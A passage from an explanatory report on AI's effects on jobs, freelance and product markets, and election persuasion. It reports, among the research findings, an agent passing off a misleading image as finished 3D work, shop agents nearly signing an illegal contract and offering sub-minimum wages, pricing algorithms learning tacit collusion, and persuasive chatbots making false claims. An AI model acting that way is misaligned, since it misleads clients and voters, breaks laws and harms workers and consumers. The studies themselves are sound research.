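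*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) measured AI adoption by how much 21,559 American firms spent on it. The heaviest spenders increased employment by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level staff grew by 12%. That entry-level growth is hard to reconcile with the fall in junior jobs across the 41 countries. The spending data come from Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses and employs two of the authors.

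A firm that is doing well can afford both more staff and more software, so growth at adopting firms doesn't show that AI created the jobs. AI could also be destroying jobs elsewhere, since in the selection argument, firms that use AI grow by taking customers from those that don't. If an adopter grows from 100 employees to 107 while its rival shrinks from 100 to 80, AI has eliminated a net 13 jobs, but a study of adopters would record only the gain. The Danish comparison would also miss job losses that adopting and non-adopting workplaces shared.

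Managers report little change. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over three years. In another international survey, by S&P Global (2026), the share of private firms reporting job losses over the past year was five percentage points higher than the share reporting gains.

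### Early evidence on agents

The Danish records stop in December 2024, when most people used AI to answer questions and draft text. AI agents spread later. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models, agents' use of software tools accounted for 0.3% of the text processed in January 2025, when the service first recorded it. The share rose to 8.5% in September 2025 and 77% in September 2026.

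*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 24 November 2026) used these records to look for effects on hiring. The paper had no direct measure of which firms used agents, so it counted a firm as more exposed if its shares did better, relative to the market, in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly. It then compared firms' exposure with the number of jobs each firm advertised over the following months.

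A firm one standard deviation more exposed than average had 2.1% lower growth in job adverts over six months and 3.2% lower over nine. The authors also looked at the release of Claude Code 2.0, an agent for programmers, in September 2025. Before the release, more exposed firms advertised at about the same rate as others. Over the next six months, their growth in adverts was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. Adverts for senior jobs showed no significant change. Exposure to AI in general did not predict growth in adverts once the authors accounted for exposure to agents. Advertised wages did not fall.

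If these results hold up, agents are reducing demand for junior staff in a way that chatbots did not. But the study measures each firm's exposure very indirectly, using 26 weeks of share prices, which move for many other reasons. The sample also contains only listed companies. Firms with higher estimated exposure were indeed more likely to mention AI agents in later reports to regulators, but only by 1.4 percentage points. Job adverts can also fall without a fall in employment, since a firm needs fewer adverts when fewer of its staff leave.

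### Layoffs blamed on AI

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The study has not been peer-reviewed.

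If the 3% figure holds for all of the roughly 165 million American workers, about 5 million have lost a job to AI, or 1.4 million a year. The estimate is rough because it depends on fewer than 40 respondents, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 4%. Workers may also be wrong about why they lost a job. The survey would also miss people who never got a first job because employers stopped hiring, which accounts for most of the decline in the payroll data.

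Announced job cuts are even weaker evidence. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. A company that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Another may cite AI because it is cutting staff to pay for AI data centres, even though AI has not taken over any of their work.

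Some announced cuts take years, fall on staff abroad or never happen, so the count can be too high. It can also be too low, because it misses employers that quietly stop filling vacancies. It also leaves out new jobs. American employers eliminate about 29 million jobs in an ordinary year, so even if AI really caused 100,000 cuts, they would be 0.3% of the total.

Falls in employment within a single industry are more informative. Goldman Sachs found that call centre employment was below its historical trend by 39% in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. Customer service is among the jobs where AI can do the most, but the bank cautioned that AI may not be the only cause.

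### Forecasts and human-level AI

Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will displace about 9% of American workers, roughly 15 million people, over a decade. That is about 1.5 million a year, close to the rate implied by Dixon's survey. The forecast depends on assumptions about which tasks AI will take over and how quickly firms will adopt it.

Displacement at that pace might barely raise the unemployment rate. If 1.5 million people a year lose their jobs and each takes four months to find another, about 500,000 are out of work at any time, or 0.3% of the workforce. If all 15 million lost their jobs within a year, the same calculation gives 3%, but the true figure would be higher because more people would be competing for the same vacancies.

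Other forecasts differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. They contrast it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Nothing in the data to mid-2026 resembles Amodei's scenario, but the five-year period he gave runs until 2030.

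The evidence so far is about AI that can do parts of many jobs, so it doesn't necessarily apply to human-level AI. Young people who missed out on jobs exposed to AI could often find other work because less exposed occupations were growing. Human-level AI would leave them mainly physical jobs and jobs where customers want a person. Experienced workers may have kept their jobs because AI lacks what they learned through practice, and they would lose this protection if AI could learn it too.

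Steady employment today is also what one would expect early on even if wages were going to collapse later. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten machines per worker, an economist who studied wages when machines could do half the tasks would find that automation had helped workers and see no sign of the coming collapse.

Comparing occupations would also become less useful. The payroll study can detect a gap only because some young workers are in jobs that AI barely affects. If AI could do almost everything, few such jobs would remain, and economists would have to rely on total employment, total pay and the share of income that goes to workers.

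## Do AI agents beat people in the markets where both compete?

To find out whether customers would choose an AI agent over a person offering the same product, researchers have to put both in front of the same buyers, because employment records can't show this. Researchers have done this for very few products so far.

### Computer games designed by people and by AI

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 American participants. In the first study, 296 amateurs each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and sent an AI coding agent three messages about how to improve it, testing the game between messages. Another 180 people who worked in creative industries, 51 of them in video games, did the same.

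For the AI's games, a language model was given the same kind of plain game and asked to make it more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote one paragraph of instructions, which the same coding agent carried out. The model couldn't play the result or revise its idea, which put it at a disadvantage. Both sides used AI to write the code, so they differed in whether a person or a model decided what the game should be like.

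Buyers tried each game and named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer then drew a random price. If the price was below a buyer's maximum, the buyer paid it and got the game. Otherwise, the buyer got the plain version for free. Buyers did best by naming what the game was really worth to them. Someone who values a game at 30 cents but names 50 might have to pay 45, and if she names 10 she might miss the chance to buy it for 20. The human designers received the buyer's maximum as a bonus.

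On average, buyers would pay 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In a separate group of 549 buyers, the AI's games also beat the professionals', but by only about half as much relative to the variation in buyers' offers. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Conlon and Schwardmann found no group of human-made hits that were better than anything from the AI, though one might expect at least a few from hundreds of different designers competing with a single model.

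Amateur designers had expected the AI's game to fetch nine cents less than their own, and professionals had expected 17 cents less. They changed their minds after reading the AI's idea, before playing its game. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that workers who don't expect AI to replace them have little reason to retrain in advance.

The AI may have won by putting more ideas into each game, not by having better taste. Its instructions averaged 235 words, compared with 89 words per game for the professionals' messages and 60 for the amateurs'. A designer who spent months on a game that could earn her a living would probably think harder about it than one working for a 37-cent bonus. Designers who had watched the AI work made better games afterwards, but these still fetched less than the AI's.

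The market also covered only one kind of product, cheap games that people designed in minutes and buyers played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about books and music, where a few stars dominate.

### Do buyers pay more for human-made goods?

Human producers could survive with worse products if customers wanted to buy from people. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether a person or an AI had designed each game. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who weren't told and 6.0 cents among those who were, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The informed buyers later remembered the type of designer correctly for 93% of games, so they had noticed the information. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

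Buyers couldn't tell the games apart without the label. They gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-designed and the human games a 58% chance.

The estimate is imprecise. Judging from the reported significance test, the label could have been worth up to about seven cents to human designers, nearly a fifth of what an amateur's game fetched. A premium that large might decide a closer contest, but here the AI's games stayed ahead even among buyers who knew who had made them.

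The designers were also strangers to the buyers, whereas a fan pays to hear a particular singer and a regular customer may like the cook. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that such familiarity might create a preference that a label does not. They also cite earlier research suggesting that people value handmade goods more and care most about human labour when a product has symbolic meaning, and a minute of falling blocks has little.

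Clients on the freelance website Upwork still hire people for the kinds of work most exposed to AI, but they seem to care less than before about which person they get. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang that followed 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for this work fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, education, work histories and ratings also became about 8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rates became more useful.

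Some freelancers may be gaining. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study published with Upwork in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours, though both companies have an interest in that conclusion.

### Whole freelance projects

AI does much worse when the job is longer and the result has to satisfy a client. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects from professional freelancers, such as animated adverts, floor plans and 3D models. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some much larger projects raised the means to 29 hours and $633. Agents get the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

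When the index launched, the best agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The freelancer's work was still better on about five projects in six, but the AI's share is growing quickly.

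In the early tests, 46% of failed projects were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. Some agents delivered files that wouldn't open, or drew a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Newer models make mistakes that are harder to spot. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

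AI judges often miss such faults. The Center for AI Safety tried one that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. An agent can win customers with bad work if the customers can't tell that it is bad.

A low success rate also makes cheap agents less of a bargain. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. On a project of average price, the client saves $633 in 15.8% of cases, or $100 per attempt. Trying the AI first therefore pays only if each attempt costs less than $100, including the time to check it. On a $200 project, the limit is $32. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, though many attempts may have cost less. (The sum assumes that the AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects.)

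Longer projects were no harder for the AI than shorter ones. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, so it may be a poor guide to which freelance jobs AI will take over first. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The index leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, so people's advantage may be larger across all freelance work than in these figures. However, Fable 5 is no longer the newest model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two newer models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

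### A shop run by AI

An agent that runs a business also faces customers who may try to take advantage of it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves and checked its purchases. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

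By December 2025, newer models with better tools had almost eliminated loss-making weeks, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required the agent to research an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. It could also now see what it had paid for everything in stock.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

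The agents nearly signed a contract to sell onions in January at a price set in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Staff had to intervene in both cases. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them behave more like a friend than a trader.

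The shop's profits don't show that an agent would beat a human shopkeeper, because nobody ran a rival shop. A fair comparison would also have to subtract the cost of the hours that people spent rescuing the business.

### How one agent could take a whole market

If agents do become reliable, a single agent might win most of the work of a given kind. A popular human freelancer can work only a limited number of hours, so she has to turn some clients away, and they hire somebody else, who gains experience and a reputation. The owner of a popular AI agent can run another copy for each new client, so no client has to use the second-best agent.

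Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, studied this in a simulated marketplace modelled on sites like Upwork. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve its skills. The platform can't observe skill directly, so it ranks bids by reputation and price. Apart from a random element, the score is

reputation^0.6 × (budget/bid)^0.4.

If an established agent with a reputation of 0.9 bids $100, a newcomer with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid less than about $54 to win. This makes it hard for the newcomer to get the jobs it needs to show what it can do.

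In one test, Chiu and colleagues measured how unequally work was divided among 100 agents that bid at random. They used the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every agent gets the same amount of work and close to 1 if a single agent gets all of it. With one type of job, the coefficient was 0.70, so work became concentrated even without a clever bidding strategy. With 64 types, it fell to 0.24, because agents had a separate reputation for each type and could specialise.

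Specialisation may protect less well against human-level AI, because an agent that was best at all 64 types of job could build the best reputation in each. The simulation had no human workers, so it shows how agents might divide a market among themselves, not whether they would win it from people. Reputation may also count for less in practice than in this formula, as now seems to be the case on Upwork. If so, a cheap newcomer would have a better chance.

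### Would a few AI companies take the profits?

If agents win a market, the companies that supply their models could end up with much of the money. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards *natural monopoly*, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more.

Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and one cent to answer a question. A single firm that answers 100 billion questions spends $2 billion, or two cents per question. If two firms each train a model and split those questions, they spend $3 billion in total, or three cents per question.

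Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a second firm can cheaply match the world's best model by training its own six months later. If that cost $50 million, the second firm would add only 2.5% to the industry's costs in this example. The leader would have about six months to recover its $1 billion before competition pushed the price down.

They expect this to continue because each further improvement in a model takes disproportionately more compute, while better algorithms keep making it cheaper to match existing models. They also think a large customer base helps less than it used to. Developers once relied on ever more human-produced data, but now they improve models largely by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

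Sharp and colleagues think cheap agents could help small firms, but they also see ways for leading firms to increase their lead. Leading firms could use their private data to build better agents, which would attract more customers and generate more data. They could also afford to run more agents than smaller rivals.

A six-month lead probably matters more in some markets than in others. For routine bookkeeping, a six-month-old model may be good enough, and customers will choose whichever model is cheaper. In a lawsuit or on a stock exchange, each side wants a better agent than its opponent's, so the leading developer can charge far more.

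Even if the makers of AI models compete fiercely, the companies that supply their compute may collect the profits. Goldstein and Salib leave the markets for chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They sketch a future in which AI companies have huge revenues but very thin profit margins. Much of that revenue could go to the compute suppliers.

### High prices without an agreement

Competition lowers prices only if sellers undercut each other, and pricing software may learn not to. Suppose two shops sell the same mug, which costs each shop $6. A hundred customers a day will pay up to $10 and buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge $10, each earns $200 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $9 wins all the customers and earns $300. Once its rival matches the cut, each earns $150.

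The shop that cut its price therefore gains $100 a day until its rival responds and loses $50 a day afterwards. If the rival takes a week to respond, the shop gains $700, then loses it over the next two weeks. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the gain is only about $4. A program that learns by trial and error could learn that price cuts lose money in the long run and leave the price at $10. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. It is hard to prosecute under laws against price-fixing agreements because the programs don't have to communicate. Sharp and colleagues cite a 2020 study as evidence that pricing algorithms can learn such strategies.

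In Chiu and colleagues' marketplace, eight language models and two simple programs competed for 16 jobs per round. The open model GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 took 14%, with winning bids that averaged 74%. In another test, the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices. The agents used them to undercut each other, so prices fell and stayed lower than when bids were secret. The agents also spent less time training.

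One likely reason is that there was too little work for all the agents. Each agent could do three jobs per round, so the ten of them could have done 30, nearly twice as many as the platform offered. An agent that kept its price high risked getting nothing, whereas each mug shop keeps half the customers at $10. Chiu and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which language models colluded and others in which they started price wars. Customers probably have most to fear in markets with two or three sellers and quick responses.

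### Who gains where AI wins

So far, researchers have shown that AI working alone has an advantage in only one market, for small digital products that it could make from start to finish and buyers could judge within a minute. Pictures, short texts and simple sound effects share these features, so AI may well win in those markets too. People still have the advantage in most paid freelance projects, and no experiment has yet had an AI-run business compete with a human-run one on equal terms.

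Who gains depends on how many agents compete. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a logo and an AI agent can make an equally good one for $20. If one company owns the only agent that can do this, it can charge $190 and keep $170, while the customer saves $10. If ten companies own such agents and don't collude, the price falls towards $20 and the customer saves nearly $180. The freelancer loses the job in both cases, unless she can accept about $20 or offer something the agent can't. She may also lose work she liked. In the games experiment, four in five amateur designers were at least moderately proud of what they had made, and national income doesn't include that pride.

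The AI itself keeps none of the money in this example. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies that AI systems would run but people would own, and the AI would keep none of the money there either. Such a company could hold property and sign contracts in its own name, and the law would require it to have identifiable human owners. The freelancer would share in its profits only if she were one of its owners, or if a government taxed the company and gave her part of the proceeds.

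## Can AI persuade voters better than people can?

Campaigns pay people to persuade voters on doorsteps, by phone and by text message. If AI is better at persuading voters, a party that relies on human campaigners could lose to one that uses AI.

AI persuades voters better than people do in text conversations between strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. It is much less clear how many votes this advantage wins, because a campaign first has to get people to listen, and most of the effect wears off.

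### AI against debaters and canvassers

In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. An effect of 10 points means agreement ended up 10 points higher than in the control group.

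Most of the human persuaders were highly skilled. One group was random laypeople, but another was the 87 laypeople who did best in a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and earned £30 an hour for research. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

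| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. No individual layperson or debater did better than the AI's average once the researchers accounted for chance.

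Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by inviting 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, their effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

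Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed worked much better and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about a minute and a half.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it made more checkable factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over people.

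The evidence doesn't show why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Accuracy seems to have mattered less. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75% of the variation, so including false claims improved the prediction. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. A reader who gets six claims in one message can't easily check them before the next message arrives. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so persuasive AI could leave voters better or worse informed.

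The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coached debaters made 54% more claims, but that was only 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a rise from about three to fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Slowing the AI also changed the length, speed and content of its messages, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

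The rules may also have exaggerated the AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared facts or have an AI draft her messages. Canvassers are also used to talking to people in person, where the AI's advantage over them might be smaller. The AI might also have less of an advantage over a friend the voter trusts.

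### From opinions to actions

A campaign needs people to act, so changing their opinions may not be enough. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

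Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested political action more directly in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two studies with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and asylum seekers' right to work. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with chatting about a neutral topic. No human persuaders took part, so these figures don't show whether AI is better than people at collecting signatures.

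The AI's success at changing attitudes did not predict its success at getting signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of models and instructions in one study and eight persuasion strategies in the other. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant. With so few comparisons, the studies could have missed a moderate correlation, but other results also suggest that the two effects have different causes. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could combine all the strategies.

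AI changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who did. Campaigns make a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Persuading an opponent to switch sides changes the margin between two candidates by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it, while getting a supporter to vote instead of staying at home changes it by one. Mobilising supporters may still be the better use of AI if it is more than twice as easy as persuading opponents.

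Voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, and the AI was less successful when the task was tedious. In one of the studies, participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking up to 100 times. A conversation with the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out one petition about child poverty.

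### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the positions again five to ten months after their conversations, most of them after about ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

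AI's lead over people had therefore shrunk to 1.5 points. Some effect remained, so it is unlikely that participants had just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that held its conversations in January would have lost most of the benefit by November.

Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect may fade soon after the conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured an effect of about 13 percentage points on support for an immigration policy immediately after a chat and about 5 points five weeks later. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations in the last days before a vote, when voters have little time to forget them or hear the other side.

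### Experiments during real elections

People may hold their choice of candidate more firmly than their views on policy. Lin and colleagues tested this before the 2024 American presidential election with chatbots that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the 2,306 American participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

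The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to an interview with one of the authors in Science in Poland. This was about four times the effect of traditional adverts in the two previous presidential elections. Another author, David Rand, told Scientific American it was "not a huge effect". About a third of the effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

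The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points before the 2025 elections and roughly one in ten respondents changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In Massachusetts, a chatbot also had a double-digit effect on views about legalising psychedelic drugs, then the subject of a state referendum. One possible reason for the difference is that American voters had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris. If so, AI should have the most influence over referendums on unfamiliar subjects and local races between little-known candidates.

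Facts about policy again worked better than appeals to a candidate's personality. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made inaccurate claims more often, even though the researchers had told the models to be factual.

### Would more capable AI persuade much better?

Vargiu and Nai also discuss an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others (*Science*, 2025), in which 19 AI models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. If that pattern continued, a thousandfold increase would add about five points. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered more, and could raise its effect by up to half. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average and 26 points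 among people who initially disagreed, but it also made more false claims.

This suggests that models get steadily more persuasive as they become more capable. But the models in these experiments were far from superhuman, and a superhuman AI might discover methods that nobody has tried.

People may also be able to take in only so many claims. When the AI went from 12 claims per conversation to 37, its effect rose by about four points. Another tripling, to 111 claims, might add about four more if the pattern held, but the reader would face a new claim every seven or eight seconds for 14 minutes. Most people would probably stop reading. A superhuman AI might do better to work out which three claims would convince a particular voter, but the experiments provide little evidence about how well that could work.

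### Getting voters to listen

The participants in these experiments earned money for reading and replying. Voters can close the window.

Chen and colleagues placed adverts on Meta's platforms to see how many people would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey. One advert offered $1 for a conversation, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, a campaign that showed the advert to 130 million American adults would get about 1.1 million conversations. If one conversation in 20 won a vote, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04% of the people who saw the advert.

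Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video adverts. But they assumed that adverts would be only 1% as effective in real life as in their experiment, while the chatbot would lose none of its effect. They chose 1% because it was the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted, and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median expert's figure of 14%, the same calculation gives about $7 per vote for adverts, far less than for the chatbot.

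In their experiments, the chatbots also persuaded people no better than campaign videos did. The models were older and typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the AI in the later experiments wrote in one reply. If the number of claims matters as much as Hackenburg and colleagues think, writing so little could explain why these chatbots had no advantage.

AI makes the conversations themselves extremely cheap. If a campaign wanted to hold a 14-minute conversation with each of 50,000 people, human persuaders would need about 11,700 hours, which would cost £350,000 at the debaters' hourly rate. AI would cost $2,500 at the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid. But at the rates they paid for adverts and gift cards, finding 50,000 willing people would cost about $130,000, whether humans or AI did the talking. The number of willing people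 would also limit the campaign long before the number of AI copies did.

### Do voters object to AI campaigners?

Many people dislike the idea of political outreach by AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue they cared about and imagine that a campaign on the opposite side wanted to talk to them about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaigner was described as a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the stated aim was to inform or to persuade.

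People rated outreach by AI worse than outreach by humans on five of the six measures in both countries. On a seven-point scale, they found it nearly 0.6 points less acceptable and rated the organisation behind it about half a point worse. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom, expected less good to come of it and were keener to avoid future campaigns. But they were no less willing to take part in the conversation. Openly persuasive outreach got worse ratings than informative outreach, whether a person or an AI did it.

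A campaign could lose votes this way among people who never use its chatbot. If 0.9% of a million voters talked to the chatbot and one in 20 of them switched to the party, it would gain 450 votes. But if news of the chatbot put off one voter in a thousand, the party would lose 1,000. However, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured opinions of an imaginary campaign and didn't ask whether it would change anyone's vote.

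Disliking AI outreach doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade once they are in a conversation. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI, and was equally persuasive in both cases. Laws that require campaigns to disclose their use of AI may therefore have more effect on who agrees to talk than on how much the conversation persuades them.

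### How far could AI move an election?

As a rough estimate, if 5% of voters have a conversation that moves them 13 points, average opinion among all voters moves by 0.65 points (0.05 × 13). Once the effect on those voters decays to the measured 1.9 points, the average shift is about 0.1 points.

The table repeats this calculation for choices between presidential candidates. It uses the three-point shift from the American experiment, a third of which remained after a month. It also shows the result if only 0.9% of voters take part, as with Chen and colleagues' advert.

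| Kind of opinion | Shift per person | Average shift if 5% take part | Average shift if 0.9% take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, immediately | 13 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Policy, after about ten months | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| US presidential candidate, immediately | 3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| US presidential candidate, after a month | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The 5% is an assumption, and these are points on a rating scale, not shares of the vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 33 out of 100 will probably still vote for the opponent, while someone who moves from 45 to 58 may well switch. The number of votes that change therefore depends on how many voters were close to undecided and whether those voters turn out.

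Even if the largest figure in the table translated fully into votes, and 0.65% of voters switched sides, the margin would change by only 1.3 percentage points. That would reverse a result of 50.5% to 49.5%, but not one of 52% to 48%.

A campaign's advantage over its rival would usually be smaller than this, because rivals persuade people too. If the other party sent elite debaters to an equally large and similar group of voters, AI's 4.6-point lead would amount to 0.23 points overall. If both parties used AI, and one party's model moved people by 13 points and the other's by 12, the difference would be 0.05 points overall. Participants in these experiments heard from only one side, so nobody knows how a voter would respond to two persuasive AIs that disagreed. The effects might cancel out, or the voter might stop listening to both.

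AI could sway more voters if it reached people who haven't agreed to talk to a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. If half of all voters used a chatbot that moved each of them two points towards one side, average opinion would move by one point, without any adverts or gift cards. People also return to these chatbots many times, and repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading, though nobody has tested that yet.

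In that case, the company that supplies the chatbot would have the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues add that suppliers could have this influence even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, because a supplier can decide which positions its models argue for. A rival party could hire better debaters or buy more adverts, but it would struggle to reach voters as often as an assistant they consult every day.

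## Has AI decided elections, and can it stand or vote in them?

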